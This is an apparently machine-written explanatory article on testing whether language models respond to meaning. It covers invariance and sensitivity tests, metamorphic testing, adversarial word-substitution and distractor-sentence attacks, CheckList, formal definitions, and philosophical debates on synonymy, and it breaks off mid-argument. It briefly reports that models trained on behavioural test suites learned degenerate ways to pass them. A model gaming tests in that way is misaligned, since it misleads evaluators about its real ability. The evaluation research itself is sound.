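# Testing whether a model responds to meaning: invariance under equivalent rewording and sensitivity to changes of meaning

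## Two questions to ask of a model: does it ignore wording, and does it notice meaning?

A language model takes a text, called its input, and returns an answer, which researchers call its prediction. People can word the same request in many ways, but changing a single word can turn it into a different request. A model that responds to meaning should give the same answer when a request is reworded, which an invariance test checks. It should also give a different answer when a change to the text makes a different answer correct, which a sensitivity test checks.

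Both tests begin with an edit, which is any rule or act that turns one input into another. The tester runs the model on the original and edited texts and compares the two predictions. To know what the comparison should show, the tester needs a source of correct answers, which software engineers call an oracle. For language, the oracle is usually a person's judgement. *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) describes an ideal oracle for film reviews, which labels every review correctly as positive or negative and rejects a recipe for mushroom risotto because it doesn't judge a film. A real classifier gets some reviews wrong and will also label the recipe.

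### One list and four questions

If we ask a model for the largest number in the list 3, 9, 4, the correct answer is 9. Changing "largest" to "biggest" doesn't change the question's meaning, so the two questions form an invariance test, which a model passes if it gives the same answer to both. Changing "largest" to "smallest" makes 3 the correct answer, so the original question and this new one form a sensitivity test, which a model passes if its answer changes from 9 to 3.

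Asking for the largest odd number is a less obvious case. The added word changes the question's meaning, and for some lists it also changes the answer. For 3, 8, 4, the largest number is 8 and the largest odd number is 3. For 3, 9, 4, however, the correct answer is 9 with or without the word "odd". A tester therefore cannot assume that a change in meaning should change the answer. Changing the answer from 9 when "odd" is added is a mistake, but a model may also keep answering 9 because it ignored the word.

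An edit can also keep the meaning but change the correct answer, though this is rarer. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, imagine a program that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" may preserve a passage's meaning but change its correct label. Wang, Wang and Yang's (2021) survey, *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, treats preserving the meaning and preserving the answer as separate properties of an edit.

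### Why one accuracy score is not enough

The usual measure of a model is accuracy, the share of test inputs it answers correctly. Suppose a test contains hundreds of lists and always asks for "the largest number". Program A ignores the question and returns the largest number on the list. Program B returns the largest number if the question contains the word "largest", and otherwise returns the first number. Both programs score 100%.

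| Question about 3, 9, 4 | Correct answer | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest number | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Biggest number | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Smallest number | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Largest odd number | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Testing all four questions does not distinguish the programs either, because each gets three right, even though they have opposite faults. Program A passes the invariance test and fails the sensitivity test. Program B fails the invariance test and passes the sensitivity test only because 3 happens to be first on the list. The tester has to look at which answers changed between which questions, which an accuracy score does not show.

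Real models can rely on similar shortcuts. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, point out that a system can do well on average by following superficial cues that usually point to the right answer. Test questions usually come from the same collection as the training examples, so the cues tend to work on both. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a gap between test accuracy and handling of negation in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. After training on film reviews, BERT correctly labelled 91.5% of the held-out examples that contained some form of negation, but it failed 84.8% of a set of short sentences built like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Some of the gap may come from the switch from films to airlines. But a review can also contain a "not" that doesn't affect its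 verdict, and a model can label such a review correctly without handling negation.

### Testing when nobody knows the right answer

The idea of comparing answers to related inputs comes from software engineering, where it offered a way around the oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define this as the challenge of telling a program's correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour on a given input. For many programs, nobody has an independent way to find the right output, a difficulty Elaine Weyuker raised in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982). *Metamorphic Testing*, by Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), proposed deriving new inputs from an old one and checking a relation that must hold between the outputs.

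One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, a person can hardly verify that no shorter route exists. But if the program reports a distance of 34 from c to a, it must also report 34 from a to c, even if it picks another route. For any stop along the route, the distances it reports from c to the stop and from the stop to a must add up to 34. Chen and his co-authors planted a bug in such a program and showed that these extra runs could expose it without anyone knowing the true distance.

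The method has two limits that also apply to language. First, each relation holds only under certain conditions. For example, swapping start and end proves nothing in a network with one-way links. Second, breaking a relation reveals an error, but satisfying it is only weak evidence that a program is correct. A program that returned zero for every pair of points would satisfy both of the rules above, much as Program A gives the same answer for "largest" and "biggest".

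Researchers first applied metamorphic testing to language two decades after it was introduced. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, reviewed 1,024 papers and found 44 that applied it to language systems with explicit relations, all from 2018 or later. They collected 191 relations from these papers. In these relations, changing the tense of a sentence should change the answer in question answering but not in sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive or negative. Whether an edit should change the output therefore depends on the task.

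In one of their tests, GPT-4 had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It answered "neutral" for the original text and "entailment" (it does follow) for a paraphrase. If the paraphrase preserves the meaning, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester can know this without a label for either. Across some 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, all since replaced by newer models, the average failure rate was 18%. But when the researchers inspected 937 of the violations by hand, only about 60% were genuine, so the 18% includes many false alarms. It also leaves out wrong answers that broke no relation. The researchers report that checking answers against human labels detects more faults, but the labelling is expensive. *LLMORPH* (2026), which presents the open-source tool from this work, still describes metamorphic testing of large language models as underexplored.

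### From pixels to words

A second line of research, on image recognition, led to similar tests. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) assumed that a small change to an image cannot change what kind of object it shows. They then searched for tiny changes that would make a network misclassify the image, and found them for every network and sample they tried. They called the altered images adversarial examples. One network labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", though to a person they looked like the originals.

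Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for regarding the changes as harmless. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range. A classifier has no good reason to respond to differences that the file format itself would throw away. Image researchers could therefore use the size of a change as a stand-in for its effect on meaning. If they kept the change small enough, they did not need to ask anyone whether the picture still showed the same thing. (Researchers later ran the reverse experiment on images too, changing what a picture shows while the prediction stays fixed.)

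Text has no equivalent of an imperceptible change to an image because, as Morris and colleagues note, two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. A small edit can also change the meaning a lot. Replacing "largest" with "biggest" preserves the meaning, but replacing it with "smallest" reverses it. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) also contrasts images with text, noting that a little noise will not make a person see a gibbon where there was a panda, but adding "not" can reverse the sentiment of a sentence.

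Language researchers borrowed the idea anyway, but required the edited text to have a similar meaning instead of requiring the edit to be invisible. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) replaced words in film reviews until a classifier's prediction changed. They chose replacements that were close to the original words in a word embedding, which represents words as points in space, adjusted so that synonyms lie close together. The attack worked on 97% of the reviews and altered 14.7% of the words on average. In one review "terrible" became "horrific" and "kids" became "youngsters", and the prediction went from negative to positive. Twenty volunteers then judged the sentiment of 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of their responses matched the original label. This is good evidence that the edits preserved the correct label, but weaker evidence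 that they preserved the meaning, since a reviewer can say something quite different about a film and still dislike it.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska argued that by 2021 much of the field had adopted image researchers' notion of robustness as a de facto standard, and that it suited language badly. Replacing words one at a time can turn "the movie was good" into "the film was nice", but not into "an enjoyable thriller". Many embeddings also place "good" and "bad" close together, because they occur in similar contexts. Requiring a model to give the same answer for all nearby words can therefore mean requiring the same answer for opposite reviews.

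Jia and Liang had instead used edits that change the meaning of a text but leave the correct answer alone. They judged reliable paraphrasing too hard to automate, because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. For each question about a Wikipedia paragraph, a procedure replaced the question's names, numbers and adjectives with others, added a made-up answer and turned the result into a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed any statement that conflicted with the true answer. Jia and Liang then added the surviving statement to the end of the paragraph. One question was which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the correct answer was John Elway. After the paragraph gained a sentence about a Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the system answered Jeff Dean.

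The average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlap with the right answer, fell from 75% to 36% across sixteen systems of the time. The 36% is a worst case, because the procedure tried up to five sentences per question and kept the most damaging one. When the researchers added one approved sentence chosen at random, the systems still lost far more than people, whose score dropped only from 92.6% to 89.2%.

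Like the word "odd" in the question about 3, 9, 4, the added sentence puts new information in the text without changing the right answer. The systems changed their predictions anyway, so judged by output, they were too sensitive. Jia and Liang nevertheless call the weakness "overstability", because they attribute it to a failure to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it. A needless change of answer can therefore come from a failure to notice a difference, and the changed prediction alone is not enough to identify the cause.

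### CheckList names the tests

CheckList, a testing method that Ribeiro and colleagues presented in 2020, combined both lines of work. Testers list the abilities a task requires, such as handling negation or names, and probe each ability with up to three types of test. The authors took two of the types from metamorphic testing and named them invariance tests and directional expectation tests. The third, the minimum functionality test, uses simple inputs with known answers, much like the small unit tests that programmers write. The examples below come from the authors' November 2019 tests of a sentiment classifier that Google sold as a service.

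| Test type | What the tester does | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple inputs with known answers | "I didn't love the food" should count as negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | Makes an edit that should not affect the prediction | Replaces "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Makes an edit that should move the prediction a certain way, or at least not the wrong way | Adds "You are lame" to a tweet, which should not make it more positive | 34.6% |

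These figures are for a product from seven years ago and are not evidence about current models. They did show that a commercial system could still fail on very simple sentences after extensive use. Microsoft's sentiment team already tested its own product carefully, but in about five hours with the method it found many bugs it had not known about.

CheckList's categories do not match the two questions about wording and meaning exactly. The invariance test in the table compares a tweet about flying to Canada with one about flying to Cuba, which have different meanings but the same correct answer. The directional test in the table can be passed without noticing meaning, because a classifier that ignored "You are lame" would still pass. Other directional tests in CheckList are stricter. One starts with two duplicate questions about the population of England, changes the country to Turkey in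 only one of them, and fails any model that still labels them duplicates. Contrast sets, which are groups of nearly identical inputs that people write so that the correct answers may differ, also require a model to change its answer when the correct answer changes. Wang and colleagues regard tests where the answer should stay the same and tests where it should change as complementary, and recommend using both.

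A small recent experiment shows that one model can score very differently on the two questions. *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (Karanam and Bhargav, 2026) tested DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on about 200 short reviews. The classifier kept its prediction in 100% of cases when words were replaced with synonyms, and in 98.5% when typing errors were added. When a negation was inserted that should have reversed the prediction, it did so in only 28.5% of cases. DistilBERT is an old, small model, and some of the failures may be due to clumsy edits, since a template inserted the negations. The perfect score also needs careful interpretation, because one of the paper's example synonym swaps turns "good" into "great", which is stronger praise, and a classifier with only two labels cannot register the difference.

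## The two requirements stated exactly

Let X be the set of inputs that a tester cares about. The model is a function f that turns an input x into an answer f(x), and the oracle is a function O that gives the correct answer O(x). Assume for now that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, and that anyone can tell whether two answers are the same. Neither assumption holds for a chatbot, but they make the definitions easier to follow, and the definitions can be extended afterwards.

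*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses an oracle that puts inputs with no correct answer in a "garbage class", just as the ideal oracle for film reviews rejects a recipe. Image classifiers have to match the oracle only on the remaining inputs.

The definitions also need an equivalence relation on the set of inputs X, written x ~ x′. It must meet three conditions: every input is equivalent to itself; if x ~ x′, then x′ ~ x; and if x ~ x′ and x′ ~ x″, then x ~ x″. Such a relation divides X into separate classes, and two inputs are equivalent exactly when they are in the same class. "Similar in meaning" does not meet the third condition, because a series of small, harmless changes can produce a sentence with a different meaning.

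Two equivalence relations between inputs matter for testing: having the same correct answer, O(x) = O(x′), and having the same meaning. People disagree about what counts as the same meaning, but the definitions work for any relation that meets the three conditions.

### Invariance and the grades of sensitivity

A model f is invariant if it gives equivalent inputs the same answer, so that f(x) = f(x′) whenever x ~ x′. Testers usually start from an edit t and check that f(t(x)) = f(x). If they can chain and undo edits, the two conditions are equivalent, because being connected by a chain of edits is then an equivalence relation.

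Sensitivity concerns pairs whose correct answers differ. The weakest version requires only that the model's answers differ too, so f(x) ≠ f(x′) whenever O(x) ≠ O(x′). A stricter version requires both answers to be correct. If "largest" becomes "smallest" in a question about 3, 9, 4, the correct answer changes from 9 to 3. A model whose answer changes from 9 to 4 meets the weakest requirement but not the stricter one.

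Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, count responses and correct responses separately. Their models take a network of points joined by links of different weights, and label each link according to whether it belongs to the set of links that connects all the points with the lowest total weight. One edit lowers the weight of an unused link enough that it enters this set and replaces exactly one other link. A "response" means that the model changes its label for at least one of those two links, and a "correct response" means that it gets both new labels right.

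Dong and Qin can also prove that some edits change no labels. If a tester attaches a second network by a single new link, no loop can pass through both the old and the new part, so every old link keeps its correct label. If the model changes its label for any old link, that is a "violation", and no one has to judge whether the edit was harmless. The proof covers the correct labels for every such edit, but the model's labels still have to be tested on a sample.

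Some models return a number with their answer, such as a probability, and a tester can require that number to move in a certain direction after the input is edited. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, write this requirement as a comparison of the outputs before and after the edit. In one of their examples, the model's confidence in its original answer must not increase, so a model that ignores the edit passes, as it does in the "You are lame" test.

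*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) closes this gap with a strict inequality. The models it tests score how well a caption fits an image. The test changes an object, colour or number in the caption so that it contradicts the image, and records how often the original caption scores higher. A model that gives every caption the same score always fails, but one that scores the altered caption even slightly lower passes.

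*What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) uses "sensitivity" differently, to mean how much a model's predictions vary when someone rephrases the instructions, so in that paper low sensitivity is good.

### Equivariance: when the answer must change by a known rule

Sometimes a tester does not know the correct answer but knows how it must change when the input is edited. For example, whatever total a model gives for 348 + 517, it must give one more for 348 + 518. This property is called equivariance, written f(t(x)) = s(f(x)), where f is the model, x is the input, t is the edit and s is the matching change to the answer. Invariance is the special case in which s leaves the answer unchanged.

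*Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* (Bloem-Reddy and Teh, 2019) studies networks that produce one output for each item in a sequence. Shuffling the items should shuffle the outputs in the same way.

Equivariance is stronger than weak sensitivity because the old answer determines what the new one must be. An equivariant model can still be wrong. A calculator that always returns one too many gives 866 for 348 + 517 and 867 for 348 + 518, so its answer changes by the right amount although both totals are wrong. But if the tester can verify one answer, every answer that the rule derives from it is also correct.

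The rule for how the answer should change has to be right for the question. Adding 1 to every number in the list 3, 9, 4 gives 4, 10, 5. The largest number rises by 1, from 9 to 10, but the largest odd number drops from 9 to 5. Adding 2 to every number raises both answers by 2, because odd numbers stay odd and even numbers stay even.

### What a model must look like if it meets both requirements

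Suppose two inputs are equivalent when they have the same correct answer, and a model is invariant under this relation. Then the model's answer depends on the input only through the correct answer, meaning that there is a function g such that f(x) = g(O(x)) for every input x. We can construct g by picking, for each correct answer a, any input whose correct answer is a, and letting g(a) be the model's answer to that input. The choice of input doesn't matter, because the model gives the same answer to all of them.

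Suppose the model is also weakly sensitive, meaning it gives different answers whenever the correct answers differ. Then any two inputs that get the same answer from the model have the same correct answer. By the same construction with f and O swapped, there is a function h such that O(x) = h(f(x)). Someone who knew h could work out the correct answer from the model's output alone.

Together, the two equations give h(g(a)) = a for every correct answer a. So g never turns two different correct answers into the same output, and the model is correct up to a renaming of the answers. To rule out a renaming, the tester needs, for each possible correct answer, one input known to have that answer. If the model gets all of these inputs right, then g(a) = a for every correct answer a, and the model is correct on every input in X.

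Bloem-Reddy and Teh prove a result similar to the first equation for models with random outputs. They consider a group of transformations, such as all the ways to shuffle a sequence, and inputs that are equally likely before and after a transformation. The distribution of outputs is invariant exactly when the output can be written as a function of independent noise and a "maximal invariant". This invariant is a quantity that has the same value for two inputs exactly when some transformation turns one into the other. For shuffled sequences, it can be the count of how often each value occurs. The correct answer plays this role in the derivation above.

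A task with three answers shows how much each requirement rules out. Keep the list 3, 9, 4 fixed and let X contain six questions about it:

| Question | Correct answer | Renaming model | Constant model | Echo model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest number | 9 | 3 | 9 | "Largest number" |
| Biggest number | 9 | 3 | 9 | "Biggest number" |
| Smallest number | 3 | 4 | 9 | "Smallest number" |
| First number | 3 | 4 | 9 | "First number" |
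| Median | 4 | 9 | 9 | "Median" |
| Last number | 4 | 9 | 9 | "Last number" |

If a model can answer only 3, 4 or 9, there are 3⁶ = 729 ways to answer the six questions. Invariance means giving the same answer to both questions in each pair that shares a correct answer, which leaves 3³ = 27 ways. Weak sensitivity means giving the three pairs different answers, which leaves 6 of those 27.

One of the six models is the renaming model in the table, which meets both requirements but gets every question wrong. Checking that a model answers "largest" with 9 leaves two of the six, and checking that it also answers "smallest" with 3 leaves only the correct one. Two known answers are enough here because only one possible answer remains for the third pair. A model that can give any answer might still answer "median" with 7, so the tester would need a third known answer.

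### Why neither requirement is enough alone

The constant model, which answers 9 to everything, passes every invariance test, whatever the equivalence relation, and fails every sensitivity test. It still gets two of the six questions right, and would do better on a test with more questions about the largest number.

The echo model repeats the question. Every distinct string gets its own output, so the model passes every weak sensitivity test without answering anything. It fails invariance when "largest" is changed to "biggest". The echo model needs more outputs than there are correct answers. If a model can answer only 3, 4 or 9, it passes every weak sensitivity test only if no two of the three pairs of equivalent questions have an answer in common. Each pair then gets exactly one answer, so the model is also invariant. Language models that write free text have no such limit, so they can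 pass every weak sensitivity test and still fail invariance.

A real evaluation can fail to catch a model that always gives the same answer. Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, reword 103 theorems with computer-checked proofs and test whether a model calls each version true or false. Their "invariance gap" is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of a theorem's wordings that the model calls true. The gap is zero when the model gives every wording the same answer, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the answers are evenly split. As they point out, a model can score zero by being wrong every time, so they rely mainly on the share of theorems that a model gets right in every wording. But all the theorems are true, so by these definitions a program that always answered "true" would get a perfect score on both measures.

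When Luz de Araujo and Roth trained language models further on examples from a suite of behavioural tests, some models learned degenerate ways to pass the tests, and their performance on ordinary data collapsed. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data prevented this.

A model can pass an invariance test with a wrong answer, even if it doesn't give that answer to every input. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, gave Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 a passage about functions and asked whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous. The correct answer is no, but the model said yes. It also said yes to two paraphrases, so it passed the invariance test on both. When they put the question in capital letters, the model correctly said no, but failed the test because its answer had changed.

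As with the shortest-route program, failing the test proves an error, but passing it does not prove that the answers are right. When more than two answers are possible, a model that changes its answer may still be wrong both times.

### When equivalent means "has the same meaning"

The derivation used the relation "has the same correct answer", but testers who reword a question use "has the same meaning". This second relation is normally finer, meaning that it divides the inputs into smaller classes. For the list 3, 9, 4, "smallest number" and "first number" have the same correct answer but different meanings. Of the six questions, only "largest" and "biggest" have the same meaning, so there are five classes instead of three. Invariance under rewording therefore leaves 3⁵ = 243 of the 729 possible models, compared with 27 for invariance across questions with the same answer.

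With the finer relation, f(x) = g(O(x)) no longer follows. The model's answer now depends only on the input's meaning, so two questions with different meanings can get different answers even if the correct answer is the same. Suppose a model answers the six questions with 9, 9, 3, 7, 4 and 4. It treats "largest" and "biggest" alike, and it never gives the same answer to two questions whose correct answers differ. It also gets "largest", "smallest" and "median" right, which covers one question for each distinct correct answer. Yet it wrongly says that the first number on the list is 7.

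The equation O(x) = h(f(x)) still holds, since weak sensitivity alone implies it, but it only means that someone who knew h could recover the correct answer from the output. To establish that the model is correct, the tester now needs a known answer for every meaning. Ordinary language has nearly as many meanings as it has different questions, so rewording can extend a set of labelled questions but not replace it.

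Requiring invariance under rewording also makes sense only when the correct answer depends on meaning alone. A program that distinguishes Modern from Early Modern English must give different answers for a sentence and its translation from one to the other, so it cannot be both correct and invariant.

Recent papers define equivalence differently, sometimes under the same name. Thomas and Thomas call two statements equivalent if they are logically equivalent and have the same truth value. If "logically equivalent" means that each statement follows from the other given the axioms of mathematics, then all 103 theorems are equivalent to one another, because any two provable statements follow from each other given those axioms. In practice, Thomas and Thomas compare only rewordings of the same theorem.

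In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) define an edit to a science problem as "semantic-preserving" if it leaves the correct solutions unchanged. Despite the name, this definition requires only that the answer stay the same. One of their edits adds a contrast with a different scenario. They describe this edit as altering the meaning, but it still counts as semantic-preserving under their definition if the solution doesn't change.

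*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, also goes beyond rewording. It treats two prompts as equivalent if they differ only in details of the user's background that don't matter for the task. Prompts from a nurse and a pilot contain different information about the user, so this equivalence too is based on the answers rather than the prompts' meanings.

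### Local and global, average and worst case

The requirements so far are global, meaning they apply to every pair of inputs in X, and no tester can try every pair. A local requirement fixes one input and covers only the inputs equivalent to it, or only those close to it.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska define local and global forms of what they call semantic robustness. In the local form, the tester applies a linguistic rule, such as negation, to one text, and the model's average performance on the resulting texts must be no more than a small margin below its usual performance. In the global form, this must hold for all the texts that the rule produces from a test set, so it still covers only one rule and one test set. In both forms, the rule may reverse the correct answer, so the model has to stay accurate rather than keep the same answer.

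Testers also have to choose between average and worst-case scoring. Suppose there are ten questions with ten wordings each. One model gets one wording of each question wrong, and another gets only the ten wordings of a single question wrong. Both models average 90% accuracy. Under worst-case scoring, where a question counts as failed if any of its wordings fails, the first model fails all ten questions and the second fails one. The second model is also perfectly invariant if it gives the same wrong answer all ten times.

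Many definitions combine a worst case with an average. The "robust error" that Tramèr and colleagues discuss takes the worst case over all small changes to each image, then averages over images. In *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) average over both inputs and changes to each input, because an average can be estimated by sampling and describes typical behaviour.

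The average change depends on how the tester draws the rewordings, and it is never larger than the worst-case change, so a low average does not guarantee a low worst case. Hiremath and Hiremath's theorem about worst-case error overlooks this. It starts from an upper bound that contains the worst-case change and replaces that change with the average, which can be smaller, so the resulting bound can be false.

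### Probabilities and free text

A language model assigns probabilities to possible outputs and usually draws one at random, so it can give different answers to the same input. De Zarzà and colleagues therefore include an "identity" edit, which changes nothing, to see how much the output varies when the input stays the same. Without this baseline, a tester may attribute random variation to the change in wording.

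Invariance can also be defined directly in terms of probabilities. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2025) calls a model coherent if it assigns the same probabilities to outputs before and after certain edits to the input. These are edits that would not change an ideal model's response, so equivalence again depends on what the right response is.

A model that gives the same output for every input is also coherent. Their method avoids this outcome by choosing the coherent model closest to the original. They prove that if the ideal model is coherent and among the models they allow, the chosen model is on average at least as close to it as the original was.

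Exact equality of probabilities is a strict requirement, so researchers measure how far apart two distributions are. One measure is the total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability over all answers and halves the sum. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

The distance alone does not generally determine whether the most likely answer changes. Suppose a model chooses between 9 and 3. If the probability of 9 drops from 55% to 45% when "largest" becomes "biggest", the most likely answer changes, although the distance is only 0.10. If it drops from 99% to 60%, the most likely answer is still 9, although the distance is larger, at 0.39.

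Errica and colleagues use this distance to compare two different texts with the same correct label. They average the model's probabilities for each text over many rephrasings of the instructions, and call the model consistent if the two averages are close. This is the probability version of requiring f to be constant wherever O is constant.

Their measure of sensitivity is the entropy of the same average, which is high when the average spreads over many labels. This measure can mistake a model's uncertainty for sensitivity. With two labels, a model that gives each of them 50% under every phrasing gets the highest possible sensitivity, although rephrasing changes nothing. Their experiments largely avoid this problem by making the models' outputs nearly deterministic.

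Free text needs a second equivalence relation, between outputs, because "9", "nine" and "The largest number is 9" are different strings but the same answer. If we write ≈ for "is the same answer as", invariance requires that f(x) ≈ f(x′) whenever x ~ x′. The derivation still works, with classes of outputs in place of single outputs, as long as ≈ meets the three conditions for an equivalence relation. But the result now depends on how strictly someone judges the outputs. A good model looks like the echo model if every difference in phrasing counts as a new answer, and like the constant model if nearly everything counts as the same answer.

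*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies both relations to confidence scores, which represent how sure a model is of a given response to a prompt. The score should stay the same when someone rewords either the prompt or the response.

De Zarzà and colleagues define invariance for whole solutions to science problems, including the reasoning steps, and require the solutions to the original and reworded problems to have the same meaning. The paper's main measurement is looser. A small language model turns each solution into a list of numbers, which a program uses to score the solution's similarity to a reference solution. An edit counts as harmless if this score changes by less than 0.05.

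The score compares each solution with the reference rather than with the other solution, so two quite different wrong solutions can get the same score and count as invariant. The 0.05 threshold also breaks the chain condition. With scores of 0.80, 0.84 and 0.88, each score is within the threshold of the next, but the first and last differ by 0.08.

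## What counts as the same meaning

The definition of invariance works with any equivalence relation, but a tester rewording real questions has to choose one. The table lists five candidates, roughly from strict to loose, each with a pair of texts that mean the same under it and a pair that don't.

| Two texts mean the same if | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| swapping them never makes a true statement false, in any context | a text and an exact copy of it | "bachelor" and "unmarried man" |
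| they are true in exactly the same possible circumstances | "Sam is a bachelor" and "Sam is an unmarried man" | "Rex has a heart" and "Rex has a kidney" |
| each follows from the other, given some background facts | "Rex has a heart" and "Rex has a kidney" | "Rex is a poodle" and "Rex is a dog" |
| readers are about equally likely to take them in each possible way | "Can you open the window?" and "Please open the window" | "Visiting relatives can be dull" and "It can be dull to visit relatives" |
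| they have the same correct answer for the task at hand, here labelling reviews positive or negative | "The plot was dull" and "The acting was awful" | "The plot was dull" and "The plot was gripping" |

Two questions have the same meaning if they have the same correct answer in every circumstance. This extends the definition by circumstances to questions, which are not true or false. "Which number is largest?" and "Which number is biggest?" have the same answer for every list. "Which number is smallest?" and "Which number is first?" have the same answer for 3, 9, 4 but not for 9, 3, 4, so they differ in meaning.

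Whether two texts follow from each other depends on what the reader may assume. With no assumptions, they follow from each other exactly when they are true in the same circumstances. The more facts the reader may use, the more statements become equivalent. For example, Quine (1951) suggests in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that the creatures with hearts are perhaps exactly the creatures with kidneys. A reader who may assume this can infer that a creature has a heart from the statement that it has kidneys, and vice versa, although it is easy to imagine a creature with only one of the organs.

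Hiremath and Hiremath use the definition based on readers' interpretations, under which an edit is semantics-preserving if the probability of each interpretation stays about the same. Unlike the stricter definitions, this one accounts for ambiguity. "Visiting relatives can be dull" may be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay, and the rewording in the table removes the second reading.

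Some definitions are looser than any in the table. For La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, an edit preserves a text's semantics with respect to a task if the ideal oracle can still label the result. In film reviews, changing "the movie was good" to "the movie was not good" meets this definition, because the new sentence still judges a film.

### Can two expressions be interchangeable everywhere?

Quine attacked the idea that some statements, such as "No bachelor is married", are analytic, meaning that they are true because of what their words mean, whatever the facts. This idea requires an account of when two expressions mean the same, so Quine examined the proposal that they do when swapping one for the other never makes a true statement false.

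Taken literally, the proposal is too strict. "Bachelor" has fewer than ten letters, but "unmarried man" has twelve, and a bachelor of arts may be married. Quine considered treating a quotation, or a fixed phrase such as "bachelor of arts", as a single word and forbidding swaps inside words. He noted that this requires a prior account of what a word is, which has its own difficulties.

This repair can make the proposal too loose. Some languages can only state which things have which properties and combine such statements with words like "not", "and" and "all". In such a language, we can swap any two terms that happen to apply to the same things, so "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" could pass as synonyms. Adding the word "necessarily" separates them, because it is necessary that every creature with a heart has a heart, but not that every creature with a heart has a kidney.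 But this works only if "necessarily" means "by virtue of meaning", which is the notion that synonymy was supposed to explain.

The definition by possible circumstances is circular in the same way. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a circumstance as a complete list that marks every simple statement as true or false. Quine pointed out that such a list could mark both "John is a bachelor" and "John is married" as true. We can rule out such a list only if we already know that "bachelor" means an unmarried man.

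A notion can be useful even if nobody can define it without circularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) describes a reply to Quine along these lines by Paul Grice and P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1956 that people can tell analytic statements from others before they have any theory of the difference. Goodman had written in 1947 that he couldn't say whether a given sentence was analytic. Testers side with Grice and Strawson in practice when they ask people whether two questions mean the same thing, and they can measure how often those people agree.

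### Likeness instead of sameness

In *On Likeness of Meaning* (1949), Goodman wanted to define sameness of meaning through the things that terms apply to, but "unicorn" and "centaur" both apply to nothing and still differ in meaning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he therefore required that two terms with the same meaning apply to the same things, and that longer expressions formed from them in the same way do too. "Unicorn" and "centaur" fail the second requirement because some pictures are unicorn-pictures but not centaur-pictures.

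No two different terms meet this requirement. Goodman counts the phrase "is a bachelor but not an unmarried man" as a bachelor-description but not as an unmarried-man-description, and we can construct a similar phrase for any other pair. He accepted this result and concluded that terms are only more or less alike in meaning. If we can tell two terms apart only by contrived phrases like this one, the terms are more alike than "unicorn" and "centaur", which we can tell apart by ordinary pictures.

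Someone who thinks "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms can object that describing a person as a bachelor is describing them as an unmarried man. On this view, Goodman has merely sorted phrases by the words they contain. His conclusion still fits common practice, since testers often ask whether a rewording is close enough to the original.

### Mates's puzzle about belief

Replacing a word with its synonym can make a plausible report of someone's beliefs implausible, even if we disregard spelling. Suppose Nina has only just come across the word "Hellenes", and a passage includes the sentence "Nina doubts that all Greeks are Hellenes." If we replace "Hellenes" with "Greeks", the sentence becomes "Nina doubts that all Greeks are Greeks", which hardly anyone doubts.

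Carnap tried to solve such problems with a stricter definition of synonymy, which required two sentences to be built in the same way from parts that match in meaning. "Brother" and "male sibling" differ in structure, which could explain why a person can be sure that all brothers are brothers and still wonder whether they are all male siblings. But "Greeks" and "Hellenes" are both single words, so a difference in structure can't explain a similar doubt about whether all Greeks are Hellenes.

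The philosopher Benson Mates published an objection in *Synonymity* (1950). Rattan and Durand (2022), in *Mates and the hierarchy*, work through it with an example by Hilary Putnam, which goes as follows:

1. Assume that "Greeks" and "Hellenes" are synonyms.
2. Nobody doubts that anyone who believes that all Greeks are Greeks believes that all Greeks are Greeks.
3. Replace the last word of this report. It now says that nobody doubts that anyone who believes that all Greeks are Greeks believes that all Greeks are *Hellenes*.
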